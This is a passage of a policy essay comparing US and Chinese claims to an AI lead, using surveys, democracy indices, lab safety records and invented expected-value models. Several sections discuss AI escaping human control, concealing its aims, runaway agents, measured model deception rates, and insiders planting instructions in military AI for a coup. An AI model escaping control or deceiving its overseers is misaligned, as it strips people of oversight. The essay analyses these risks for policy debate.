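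Possible causes of the American decline include Trump's tariffs, his threats to take control of Greenland, a cut in aid to Ukraine and the war against Iran (Al-Monitor, 2026). Aris (2026), in *Global democracy perception of US collapses*, reports that people in 85 of the 98 countries sided with Greenland over the United States. A defender of a US lead might blame the decline on dislike of one president, but threatening an ally's territory is also evidence of how a government treats weaker countries.

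### Americans' opinion of America

Pew Research Center asked both Americans and people in the other 36 countries three of its 2026 questions. Pew's *Comparing how Americans and others around the world view the United States’ global role* (2026) is the source of the figures in the table. Each party's column includes people who lean towards it.

| Share who agree that the US... | Other countries (median) | Americans | Republicans | Democrats |
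|---|---|---|---|---|
| contributes to peace and stability around the world | 35% | 57% | 82% | 35% |
| takes other countries' interests into account | 32% | 46% | 70% | 24% |
| respects its own people's personal freedoms | 39% | 57% | 79% | 38% |

Americans think better of their country than outsiders do, by 14 to 22 points. Support for the party in power seems to explain much of the gap. National loyalty should affect Democrats as much as Republicans, but Democrats' answers are close to the outsiders' or lower. Democrats may well have answered differently when Joe Biden was president.

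Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of Americans in June 2026 thought it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. The share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. Pew did not ask whom the lead would be important for, so some of them may have been thinking of American jobs and others of the fate of humanity.

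The same table cannot be made for China because neither Pew nor Public First polled there, which leaves no Chinese figure to compare with the 26% of outsiders who say that China respects its people's freedoms. Such a figure would also be hard to interpret. The Democracy Perception Index asks people about democracy in their own country, but Democracy Without Borders (2026) warns that favourable answers from countries with restricted media may reflect what the state has told people. Some respondents may also be afraid to criticise their government to a stranger. The comparison can therefore reflect badly on Americans but not on the CCP, and the lack of reliable Chinese data is not evidence in the CCP's favour.

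### Why outsiders are not neutral judges

The six countries that prefer the United States have reasons of their own. Japan, South Korea and the Philippines are American treaty allies, and Japan and the Philippines have territorial disputes with China. India has fought a war with China over their border. In Pakistan, by contrast, 90% of people have a favourable view of China and only 15% have one of the United States. *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (Silver, Schulman and colleagues, 2026) lists Pakistan among the countries that China has helped to finance. It also reports that people in poorer countries tend to like China more, with a correlation of −0.50 between income per person and favourable views. Chinese loans and trade may partly explain this.

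Partiality is not a good reason to discard these answers. A Filipino who thinks China is bad for the Philippines may be partial to the Philippines, but an impartial judgement has to count the effects on Filipinos too. If she is right about her own country, her answer is part of the evidence for that judgement, and so is the answer of a Pakistani who is right that China has been good for Pakistan. Neither answer is enough to establish China's overall effect across all countries.

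A fair total would count people, but Pew's medians count countries, so Singapore's 6 million people matter as much as India's 1.46 billion. Across the 36 countries, the median favourable rating was 37% for the United States, as Axios' *Trump's America gets global side-eye* (2026) also reports, and about 51% for China. Weighting each country's result by its population gives averages of roughly 41% and 45%, which shrinks China's lead from about 14 points to 4. Most of the change comes from India, which has more than a third of the people in these countries and prefers the United States by 45% to 23%. An impartial ranking of two countries should not be so sensitive to one neighbour's quarrels, but if India had quarrelled with Washington in 2026 instead of with Beijing some years earlier, China might have led the weighted result by a wide margin.

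Outsiders' politics also affect their answers. In Pew's 2025 survey, 53% of Australians on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI, but only 15% of those on the left did, even though both groups have the same nationality, the same allies and much the same trade. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who did not. Many respondents probably had no separate opinion about American AI policy and answered according to how they felt about America. If so, the 37% from early 2025 would probably be lower now, because America's general reputation has fallen. However, American models still did better than Chinese ones in Public First's poll a year later.

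The public can also be wrong about facts, or at least give pollsters very different answers about them. In June 2026, Pew found that 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in AI and 12% thought the United States was. In Public First's poll, 51% of Americans put their own country ahead and 24% put China ahead. Pew let people answer that they were not sure, and a third did.

All these answers concern present governments. Median approval of American leadership has ranged from 30% under Trump to 49% in Barack Obama's first year. Anthropic wants its proposed American lead in place by 2028, and Americans will elect a new president that November, so no survey has yet covered the government that would be in charge for most of that lead. That could make outsiders more or less hopeful, but either way they would depend on the result of an election in which they can't vote.

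Even informed and unbiased approval from outsiders would not justify a country's AI lead. A government might be popular in thirty countries because it lends them money, while persecuting a minority at home that pollsters cannot freely interview. A survey of outsiders leaves out the harm to that minority.

### Using the test on an argument

A wide gap between how a country's citizens and outsiders see it calls for an explanation, and the first thing to consider is who is in a better position to know. Americans know more than Brazilians do about how free people are in America. So when 57% of Americans and 39% of outsiders say that the US government respects its people's freedoms, ignorance abroad may well be the reason. Brazilians know more about whether American policy takes account of Brazil. The smaller gap on that question, 46% to 32%, is therefore more awkward for someone who claims that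 a US lead would be good for everyone. (The fact that most Americans don't agree with the statement either is more awkward still.)

Broad agreement among outsiders modestly supports a superiority claim. Suppose outsiders would be one and a half times as likely to favour a US lead if it were better for the world as they would be if it were not. Someone who gave a 50% chance that a US lead is better should then raise that to 60% on learning that outsiders favour it. Agreement in thirty countries does not provide thirty independent pieces of evidence, because people in all of them have been reading about the same tariffs and the same war.

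Neither country can currently say that the rest of the world agrees it should lead. An American can cite surveys about AI, in which outsiders trust China less than America, but a Chinese official can cite general surveys, in which outsiders now often prefer China. Both sides would also have to explain why so many people trust their own governments, the EU or Japan more than they trust either country.

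A better survey would ask a Kenyan what would happen to Kenya if the United States had far more capable AI than anyone else for two years, and then ask the same about China. It would also ask about AI that both countries share or that neither dominates. One reply on LessWrong pointed out that people rarely face a choice between AGI in America and AGI in China, and that the real choice may be whether China gets it a few months later or closer to a year later. Respondents would first need some information, preferably from people on both sides. Their reasons would be more useful than the percentages. If a Kenyan engineer says she would prefer an American lead because an American newspaper could expose abuse of that lead, people in both America and China can check whether that is true.

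## Comparing how each country would use an AI lead

The claim that one country's values are superior is partly a forecast of what its government would do with an AI lead and partly a moral judgement about whether that would be good. Many advocates don't name the specific feature of a country that matters to them, and nobody can test a forecast that rests only on "American values" or "Chinese civilisation". A Kenyan engineer who prefers an American lead because American newspapers could expose its abuse does name one, and anyone can look up how a government treats newspapers.

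To apply the feature test, the engineer names the feature, gives evidence that the country has it and would keep it while leading in AI, and says what change would make her withdraw her support. For example, she might stop preferring an American lead if the US government began jailing reporters who wrote about its AI systems. If that happened and she still preferred an American lead, a free press was not her main reason.

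An engineer who supports an American AI lead because of some feature of the United States, such as a free press, should decide in advance what change would end her support. Otherwise, once reporters are in prison, she may decide that she really valued independent courts, and once the courts lose their independence, that she really valued elections. If China acquired the feature and the United States lost it, she should prefer a Chinese lead.

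The comparison covers only the countries that could realistically lead in AI, the United States and China. Denmark is more democratic than both, but nobody expects it to lead. A defender of a US lead therefore has to show only that the United States does better than China on a feature such as democracy, even if it doesn't do well.

### Separating Chinese culture from CCP rule

Taiwan shares a language and much of its culture with mainland China, but the CCP has never governed it. It was under martial law until 1987. Freedom House is an American organisation that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties. According to Focus Taiwan, it credits Taiwan with regular, peaceful transfers of power since 2000 but criticises its weak protections for migrant workers. Taipei Times (2026) reports that Taiwan scored 93 out of 100, second in Asia behind Japan. Freedom House's *NEW REPORT*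 (2026) gives the United States 81 and China 9.

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based in Sweden, asks more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to rate countries on hundreds of points. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the project's scores for 2025 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Taiwan | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House, out of 100 | 93 | 81 | 9 |
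| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| V-Dem: legislature, courts and civil liberties | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| V-Dem: equality between social groups | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| V-Dem: quality of public deliberation | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.23 |

Expert ratings are uncertain, and V-Dem publishes a standard deviation for each score. If the errors are independent, the gap between the United States and China on the main index is nearly ten standard deviations, while the gap between Taiwan and the United States is less than two. So it is very clear that the United States is more democratic than China, but only fairly likely that Taiwan is more democratic than the United States.

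Taiwan's record shows that people with a Chinese cultural background can sustain a democracy. It is weaker evidence that the mainland would become one, since Taiwan has only about 23 million people and has long relied on American protection. Americans can also use Taiwan to check their own reasons for opposing a Chinese lead. An American who objects because of CCP rule should drop that objection if the mainland adopted institutions like Taiwan's. If the American would still object, the reason is partiality, fear of any strong rival, or a dislike of Chinese people.

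### Separating America from democracy

The US score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, and the country dropped from 20th place to 51st. The steepest decline was in the score for legislative limits on the president, which fell from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest in over a hundred years, because Congress had largely stopped supervising him. President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. The score for the courts fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

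Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for more than fifty years. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators criticize its inflated language and what they consider arbitrary boundaries between categories. But they stand by the data and agree that the decline in American democracy was the largest in a single year in the country's history.

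Freedom House found a much smaller decline in 2025, of 3 points out of 100, and still rates the United States as free. It also measured a 12-point fall over two decades under presidents of both parties, so the decline began before Trump.

Neither had yet judged the 2026 elections. V-Dem reassesses election quality only when a country votes, so its 2025 figure relies on the 2024 election. On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 54 seats in the Senate and about 255 in the House (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). American voters can evidently still take power away from a president's party, which Chinese voters cannot do to the CCP. It is not yet clear whether the new Congress will restrain Trump, who is due to stay in office until January 2029. Nord and colleagues calculate that countries have reversed roughly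 70% of recent episodes of democratic decline, often around the end of the first electoral cycle.

These scores describe how a government treats the people it governs, and most of humanity lives under neither government. American elections protect a Kenyan from the misuse of American AI only if enough American voters care about Kenyans or if the misuse also harms Americans. People in other countries therefore have more reason to look at how each government behaves abroad.

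### Surveillance and repression

The case against the CCP is strongest in Xinjiang, where the authorities have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims since 2017. Anthropic describes how security agencies there combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring. This is direct evidence of how the CCP uses AI when nobody can stop it, and the United States has not used AI against its own citizens in any comparable way.

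American practice has got worse, though. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, report that Freedom House gave the United States 73 out of 100 for internet freedom in 2026, four points above the "partly free" category. Its reasons include federal surveillance of online activists and the prosecution of journalists who covered protests against immigration enforcement in Minnesota. The Kenyan engineer would have to consider whether those prosecutions come close to the change she named. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) still places China among the worst countries for internet freedom.

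Freedom House lowered the American score even though the US government paid for much of its internet report for years, which a Chinese critic might cite as a reason to dismiss these ratings. Hendrix and Jahangir write that, because of the Trump administration's cuts, Freedom House could consult independent experts on only some of the countries this year and relied on staff-written summaries for the others. A change of two or three points is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, but the gap between the two countries is far too large for the new method to explain.

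It is harder to show that the CCP makes other countries more repressive. Anthropic writes that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have helped foreign autocrats stifle dissent. A sale alone doesn't prove this, because a government that buys cameras after a wave of protests was probably planning a crackdown anyway and might have found another supplier. Companies in Israel and Europe, for example, have sold spyware to governments that used it on journalists. To measure the effect of Chinese exports, researchers would need to compare the buyers with similar governments that bought elsewhere or not at all. If the exports made little difference, the harm would fall mainly on the 1.4 billion people in China. That would still matter a great deal to an impartial judge, but people in other countries, such as Kenya, would have less to fear.

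### Force and coercion abroad

China has a better record on war than the United States. China has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The United States has fought several since then, and in February 2026 it and Israel attacked Iran, starting a war that lasted months.

It is less clear how well this predicts the use of an AI lead. For most of this period the United States was by far the stronger military power, and China may have held back because it expected to lose. How each government treats much weaker places is a better guide to what it would do with a large advantage, and neither record would reassure a small country. The United States seized Venezuela's president and threatened to take Greenland from Denmark, an ally. China threatens Taiwan with force, and Focus Taiwan reports that Freedom House is concerned about Beijing's efforts to influence the island's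 policymaking, media and democratic institutions.

Advocates of a US lead have a weaker case than they once did when they argue, as they sometimes do, that American power also spreads freedom. According to Democracy Without Borders, Freedom House found that the United States and the members of the European Union have turned sharply away from foreign aid that promotes political rights and civil liberties. It also found that a growing number of authoritarian governments are working together to undermine civil society groups and election monitoring. A Chinese lead might strengthen that campaign, but the United States no longer opposes it as it once did.

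People who agree on these facts may still disagree about what they show. Someone who thinks removing a dictator by force can be justified will judge the seizure of Venezuela's president differently from someone who thinks sovereignty protects even bad governments. Many people in poorer countries hold the second view, partly because stronger countries once ruled them.

### Safety practice in the laboratories

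Anthropic's evidence that Chinese laboratories are less careful should be cited with its dates. Its count of the labs that had published safety evaluations describes 2025. DeepSeek's R1-0528, which did very badly in the American government's test, came out in May 2025. The newest comparison, in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused weapons-related requests far less often than American models, is from April 2026. These results still hold for the models tested, but they do not describe the models of December 2026, and anyone who quotes DeepSeek's result as a fact about Chinese AI in general overstates it. Similar results for two companies about a year apart do suggest a lasting difference, but they do not show how large it is now.

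The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran the DeepSeek test, so one side in the rivalry was evaluating the other side's model. But DeepSeek had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so a laboratory in a third country, such as Kenya or Brazil, could repeat the test.

These evaluations mostly measure whether a model refuses to help people do harm. They are weak evidence of whether a company can keep its own AI under control, because a model could refuse every request about biological weapons and still break into a stranger's computer to finish a task. The American record on control in 2026 is poor, given the runaway OpenAI agents and the milder incidents at other companies.

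Unequal disclosure also distorts the comparison. The public knows about these incidents because American companies and their employees talked about them. Most leading Chinese labs had not even published ordinary test results by 2025, so the lack of similar reports from China is very weak evidence that nothing similar happened there. Current evidence favours American labs on publishing tests and refusing misuse, but it does not show which country's labs control their systems better.

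### Sharing the gains

When a Chinese company releases a model's weights, a Nigerian bank can run the model without anyone's permission, but a criminal can also run it and remove the safeguards. Anyone judging China's record on sharing technology therefore has to count both the benefits and the safety risks of these releases. Both may soon matter less, because Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, according to Anthropic.

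Governments have done little to show that they would share the gains from AI widely. Trump's orders effectively eliminated several US foreign aid agencies, and China's offers of training places and weather warnings are small compared with the wealth an AI lead might produce. Neither country divides its current wealth very equally. On V-Dem's measure of equality between social groups, which covers rights and power as well as resources, the United States ranks 94th in the world and China 160th.

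Some people expect the CCP to share more wealth at home, since it is still officially a communist party and already restrains billionaires. Others answer that a government looks after people because it needs their work or their votes. If AI did most of the work, Chinese citizens would have neither to bargain with, while Americans would still have their votes. This argument for the United States is plausible, but Americans have not so far used their votes to distribute wealth equally. Nobody has good evidence about how either country would behave in an economy that barely needed workers.

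### Moral progress and one Australian's preference

Openness to moral change is the hardest feature to measure. V-Dem's score for public deliberation comes closest to measuring it, because it covers whether politicians give reasons for their policies and consult people widely. The United States ranks well above China on this score but only 91st in the world.

An essay by an Australian with many American friends, who wondered whether supporting a US lead was merely selfish, relies mainly on this feature. The writer concedes more to the CCP than American advocates usually do. Judging mainly by welfare over the very long run, the writer thinks today's persecution of minorities would matter little compared with trillions of future lives. The writer also suggests that a party nobody could overthrow might have less reason to police speech, and that superintelligent planners might avoid economic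 disasters like the Great Leap Forward. Life under a CCP lead could then be fairly good for most people.

The writer's main objection to a Chinese lead is that the resulting world would probably never become much better. The best possible future may depend on moral ideas that nobody has had yet. The writer thinks most recent moral progress, such as greater concern for women, ethnic minorities and animals, began in the West, and that liberal societies are likelier to continue it. Citing Taiwan, the writer suggests that this difference comes more from government than from culture. The writer also says that fewer people in China work on the risk of losing control of AI. Because the United States is ahead, the writer expects that any Chinese lead would be narrow and both sides would race, whereas a large American lead would leave time for caution. The writer finds the effect on the risk of war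 too unclear to judge, but still prefers that the United States lead.

This is a serious attempt at impartiality, but its measure of progress is open to challenge. The writer, who shares the utilitarian view and the concern for animals, counts it in the West's favour that both are more common there. A Confucian who measured progress by respect for parents and duty to the community might rank the countries the other way. The argument is safer if it relies on freedom to criticise prevailing ideas, because that freedom helps people correct their mistakes whichever moral view is right.

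The writer's argument about minorities is also troubling. It discounts them partly on the grounds that they would make up a tiny share of a future CCP-led population, perhaps because the state had forcibly assimilated them. By this reasoning, persecution counts for less if it succeeds in shrinking the minority. People who think individuals have rights will reject that, and the writer admits that the CCP looks considerably worse if rights matter in themselves.

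Readers of the essay objected that it treats the CCP as fixed, although Chinese leaders' outlook has changed dramatically several times in the past century. The writer could reply that a party with powerful AI might be able to prevent the next change. But the same worry applies to an American president, who currently depends on officials and soldiers who can refuse orders.

The argument about narrow and wide leads, like Anthropic's premise about a close race, favours whichever country is already ahead.

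### Whether fear of losing power would make the CCP careful

In June 2026 another writer, a citizen of a country allied with the United States, argued that the CCP's intense concern with staying in power, a standard criticism of the party, counts in its favour. The writer reasoned that if the greatest danger is an AI that nobody controls, the most useful quality in a government is a willingness to shut it down. On this view, the party's leaders might well see a data centre full of superhuman minds as a rival government, and the more they care about keeping power, the more likely they are to shut it down.

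As evidence, the writer says China already puts other aims ahead of speed. It turned away Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington lifted a ban on selling them, and it publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. American companies ignored a 2023 call for a six-month pause, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train a model without adequate safety measures. The writer found no sign that censorship had made Chinese models better at deceiving people. In one comparison of open models, the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5%, while two OpenAI models scored 47% and 59%. The comparison did not include the strongest American models, so it is weak evidence about the frontier.

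The writer concludes that the race itself does the most harm and that a Chinese victory would not be much worse than an American one, but not that China should win. American engineers can warn the public, whereas a Chinese engineer would have to persuade superiors who may not want to hear bad news, as happened at Chernobyl. The writer also thinks that American labs do more safety work and that China is unlikely to win.

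The evidence of caution has other explanations. Refusing American chips helps China's own chip industry, and protecting jobs helps prevent unrest. Neither shows that officials would stop a powerful model because it might escape control. The party's fear could also lead it to adopt such a model, since an AI that enforced loyalty and detected dissent might look like its best protection. And fear helps only if leaders recognise the danger in time, which would be difficult if an AI concealed its aims or junior officials concealed its faults.

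The two essays can be combined, although they seem to be about different subjects. Suppose the first very powerful AI has some chance of escaping control, and that the American government would stop an escape in 30% of cases and the Chinese government in 50%. Suppose also that a controlled American AI is worth 1, a controlled Chinese AI is worth less, and an uncontrolled AI is worth nothing. If the chance of escape is 10%, a Chinese lead is better only if a controlled Chinese AI is worth more than about 0.98. This threshold falls to 0.87 if the chance of escape is 50%, and to 0.67 if it is 90%.

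These numbers are all invented, but they show where the writers disagree. Even if escape were certain unless a government prevented it, the threshold would be 0.6. The Australian thinks a CCP-led future would miss most of what is possible, which implies a value well below 0.6, so the argument about fear would not change the Australian's mind, whatever the risk of escape. Someone who thinks the two futures are about equally good would readily accept the argument. But if the CCP is no more likely than the US government to stop an escape, the argument does not support a Chinese lead.

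### When to withdraw support

| Feature | How firm the present difference is | A change that should alter support |
|---|---|---|
| Voters can remove leaders | Well supported, favours the United States | A president ignores an election result, or China holds competitive national elections |
| Courts and press can expose misuse | Well supported, but the gap has narrowed under the present US government | American prosecutors regularly jail reporters, or Chinese courts begin to rule against the party |
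| Restraint in using AI to repress people | Well supported at home, weaker for exports | Washington tracks a minority as Beijing has in Xinjiang, or Beijing dismantles that system |
| Restraint abroad | China has fought fewer wars, but its conduct with a lead is uncertain | China attacks Taiwan, or Congress regains control over the use of force |
| Safety practice | Favours American labs on published tests and refusals, unclear on control | Chinese labs match American testing, or outside inspectors find one country's labs clearly worse at control |
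| Sharing of gains | Poorly supported either way | One country makes a binding commitment to share and keeps it |
| Openness to moral change | Favours the United States if free criticism is what matters | American universities and newspapers lose that freedom, or Chinese ones gain it |

Some of these differences are likely to last longer than others. A new US president in 2029 could change how the country treats its allies within weeks, and could restore independent oversight more slowly. A new Chinese leader could also change course, as Deng Xiaoping did after Mao, but the public would have no vote on it. People who oppose a US lead because of Greenland are mainly judging the present government, whereas those who support one because the US holds elections are relying on a lasting institution. Comparing the two countries' records can't show whether either country's features would affect what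 a powerful AI does.

The features also conflict, and the table includes no method for weighing them. Someone who cares most about avoiding war may favour China on today's record, while someone who cares most about political freedom will favour the United States, and neither is necessarily biased. Partiality is a more likely explanation when someone can describe many changes that would make China worse but none that would make them stop supporting the United States.

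## From better values to a better outcome

Suppose an American has compared the two countries fairly and concluded that American values are better for everyone. She may think this settles whether the United States should race for an AI lead. But a country's values only affect the world through what people do with the technology, so five other things also have to be true:

1. The lead is large enough to matter and lasts long enough to use.
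2. People keep control of the AI.
3. The country's institutions decide how to use it, rather than a small group or a company.
4. Those institutions survive the power they gain.
5. Pursuing the lead does not cost more than it wins.

A Chinese citizen who thinks Chinese values are better needs the same five.

### Lead in what?

Bauschard asks people who warn of a Chinese lead, "Lead in What?" A country can be ahead in benchmark scores, cyber offence, cyber defence, robotics, energy or the ability to use AI in its institutions, and different countries can lead in different areas. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories, cars and hospitals. Bauschard thinks the important leads are specific gaps that change what one side can do to the other, such as the ability to launch cyberattacks that the victim can neither detect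 nor recover from.

Many kinds of AI lead would not spread a country's values. If American models write the best software, a Kenyan company that buys access to them gets better software, but Kenyans still live under the same laws. Anyone who expects better values to improve the rules for everyone has to name a capability that would give the leading country influence over those rules.

Anthropic distinguishes four areas of competition: the most capable models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It considers models the most important because it expects that a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, thinks deployment would take far longer. He studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades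 to transform armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI follows the same pattern, a 12-month lead in models could end before it much affected the balance of power.

One of Ding's readers objected that he hardly considers AI that improves itself. The objection looks stronger now. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. But armies and companies still have to reorganise to use better models. Ding mentions an OpenAI team whose AI wrote all the code for a product, and whose engineers for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the code.

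The size of the gap matters too. Amodei suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. Anthropic's target is a lead of 12 to 24 months, and Amodei does not say how much of that advantage a shorter lead would give.

A short lead could become a long one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a leader might file patents on an unprecedented scale or use its temporary influence to shape international regulation in its favour. Keeping a lead this way would give foreigners little evidence that the country has better values. Anthropic expects a lead to grow more naturally, because the country with more computing power makes faster research progress. But Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that rivals can steal research and model weights. The Soviet Union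 obtained key information from the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy.

### Choosing between gaps in time

As the reply on LessWrong pointed out, the choice is usually about how long China's delay will be, though advocates often compare a world with only American AI to a world with only Chinese AI. Tighter chip controls, for example, might lengthen the delay from 3–6 months to 6–12 months.

The advocate then has to explain what the United States would do with the extra months. It could repair weaknesses in power grids before other countries had the tools to attack them, and the repairs would still be useful after China caught up. It could also do more safety research. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. It is harder to see how six months would let Americans write lasting rules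 for the world, since China could reject them once it had similar AI.

Slowing down to be careful also uses up the lead. If the United States has a 12-month lead and slows down for 12 months, China may have caught up by the end, leaving no lead to deter anyone or give Washington leverage. Anthropic wants a lead for caution, deterrence and influence, so it would have to decide how much of the lead to give up for caution and how much to keep for the other two.

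### Keeping control

If people lose control of an AI, it hardly matters whether they were American or Chinese. Bauschard accuses Amodei of forgetting this by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would stay under the state's control. That is slightly unfair, because Amodei mentions both possibilities for Chinese projects. The criticism does apply to anyone who expects Chinese labs to lose control of their AI but leaves that danger out of their forecast for American labs.

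Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive lead in AI is hard to combine with reliable control. They accept the assumption of many race advocates that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Gradual progress probably would not produce one, because other countries would see it coming and either keep up or interfere. The advantage would have to come from a very rapid jump in capability, perhaps because the AI was improving itself. Losing control would be most dangerous with an AI that could defeat every army, and a rapid jump also makes control harder, because methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones and engineers would have little time to develop new methods.

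Someone who expects an overwhelming lead should therefore be less confident about control than someone who expects a modest one. The argument is only a weak objection to a lead in medical AI, for example, because that lead doesn't require such a jump.

In his November essay, Amodei argues that the odds of an AI disaster depend on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. That is a good reason not to treat any estimate of the risk as permanent. But a race affects those choices, because a developer gives up more by holding a model back when a rival is close behind.

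### Who would decide

Elections and courts can guide the use of AI only if elected officials and judges have authority over it. American AI companies now make many of the important decisions themselves. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the September agreement at the White House is voluntary and covers six companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring some transparency, but in November Amodei was still outlining possible legislation on testing and the pace of development.

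Amodei worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. Anthropic's independent Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to hold the company to its mission. The trust may restrain Anthropic's executives, but it does not put the company's AI under democratic control, because American voters do not choose the trustees.

Even if elected institutions did take charge, they might not survive the power they gained, because AI could replace the soldiers and officials who can now refuse orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a dictator could build a totally loyal army of drones and robots, or how insiders could plant instructions in military AI and use it in a coup. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controlled an AI that could defeat foreign armies would have the same advantage over everyone at home. They think a race increases this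 danger because the government would develop the AI quickly and in secret, giving the public little chance to object.

### Is concentrated power acceptable when it is American?

Some critics see a double standard among advocates of an American lead, who fear what the CCP would do with overwhelming power but seem much less worried about an American president or company having it. The critics suspect that a country's treatment of others would depend more on its power and needs than on its national identity or history. They also object to treating "America wins" and "democracy wins" as the same event, since the United States could lead in AI and stop being a democracy.

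The best reply is that constitutional limits make a difference. A Chinese lead would begin with one party in control of the government, the courts and the army. An American president has to deal with judges, Congress, state governments and voters, who have just given both houses of Congress to the other party. Even someone pessimistic about American institutions can think that a small group would be less likely to end up with all the power under an American lead. If the chance is close to 100% under a Chinese lead and 50% under an American one, advocates have a good reason to treat the two differently.

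This reply works as a comparison between the two leads, but it doesn't show that an American lead would be safer than having no dominant country. If the chance of extreme concentration were 20% with several countries roughly level, an American race for dominance would raise it to 50%.

The present limits may also work less well against AI. Amodei writes that existing legal and constitutional protections are "not fully equipped" for the danger. He proposes letting courts or a legal review panel switch off autonomous weapons, and giving anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he also rejects mass surveillance and propaganda against a democracy's own people, and has suggested that a constitutional amendment might be necessary. But he considers the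 same tools legitimate against autocracies abroad, so these limits too would mainly protect Americans.

### Putting numbers on the argument

An invented example shows how these conditions affect the value of a lead. Suppose that a world shaped by American values would be 40 points better, on a 100-point scale, than one shaped by Chinese values. Suppose also that racing has a 0.3 probability of producing a lasting American lead. If it does, the probability that people keep control of the AI is 0.7. If they keep control, the probability that American institutions decide how to use the AI, and survive doing so, is 0.5.

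Out of 1,000 attempts, the lead would last in 300. People would keep control in 210 of those, and institutions would decide the outcome in 105 of the 210. A 40-point difference in values therefore produces an expected gain of only 4.2 points (0.105 × 40).

To compare this with the cost of racing, suppose that a good future is worth 60 points and a catastrophe would reduce it to zero. Each percentage point of added catastrophe risk then costs 0.6 points, so an added risk of 7 percentage points cancels the whole gain. Different figures can make the lead look much better or worse:

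| Case | Difference in values | Lead lasts | Control holds | Institutions decide | Expected gain | Added risk that cancels it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 40 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| A decisive lead makes control harder | 40 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| All three conditions are likely | 40 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 17.3 | 28.8 |
| All three are likely, but values are similar | 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 7.2 |

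In the third case, racing for the lead is clearly better. If racing added 3 percentage points of risk, that would subtract 1.8 points and leave a net gain of about 15.5. The lead is worth almost the same in the last case as in the first, although the difference in values is only a quarter as large. Two people can therefore disagree greatly about how bad the CCP is and still put the same value on racing.

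Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have been met, so the estimate of how often people keep control of advanced AI should cover only the cases in which the lead lasts. People might keep control in 700 of 1,000 attempts overall but in only 120 of the 300 in which the lead lasts, because lasting leads come mostly from AI that improved itself very quickly. The second row of the table shows this case, which reflects Katzke and Futerman's argument.

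The dependence could also go the other way. Anthropic expects a wide lead to give developers time to be careful. If so, control would hold more often when the lead lasts. Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would be safer. He cites a model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues in which each team knows only its own progress. In that model, an extra competitor makes the race more dangerous at low levels of capability but less dangerous at high ones.

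The calculation also has to count only what a policy changes. Suppose the United States would have a 0.2 chance of a lasting lead without racing, and racing raises it to 0.3. With the other starting figures, racing is then worth 1.4 points, and an added risk of about 2.3 percentage points would cancel that gain. An advocate who credits a few months' extra delay with the whole 4.2 points is counting value that the policy didn't add.

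The example is crude because it treats every failure as worth nothing. A lead that lasted eight months might still leave the world with better cyber defences, while a coup by people who controlled the leading AI could be worse than never having had the lead.

### What racing could cost

Racing could add several percentage points of catastrophe risk by starting a war. Katzke and Futerman argue that if American superintelligence could make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China would have a reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the Americans finished building it. If Chinese spies can steal the technology, the American lead disappears, but if they can't, an attack becomes more attractive. Bauschard similarly writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window".

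This danger is greatest for a decisive and secure lead, which is the kind advocates most want. China would have much less reason to start a war over a modest lead in commercial software.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung (2025) argues that racing would also make safety research less likely to succeed, and that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. He thinks international agreements, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could be a much less risky way to prevent a rival from gaining such an advantage.

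But an agreement is useful only if both sides keep it. Katzke and Futerman describe the AI race as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. On these figures, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine.

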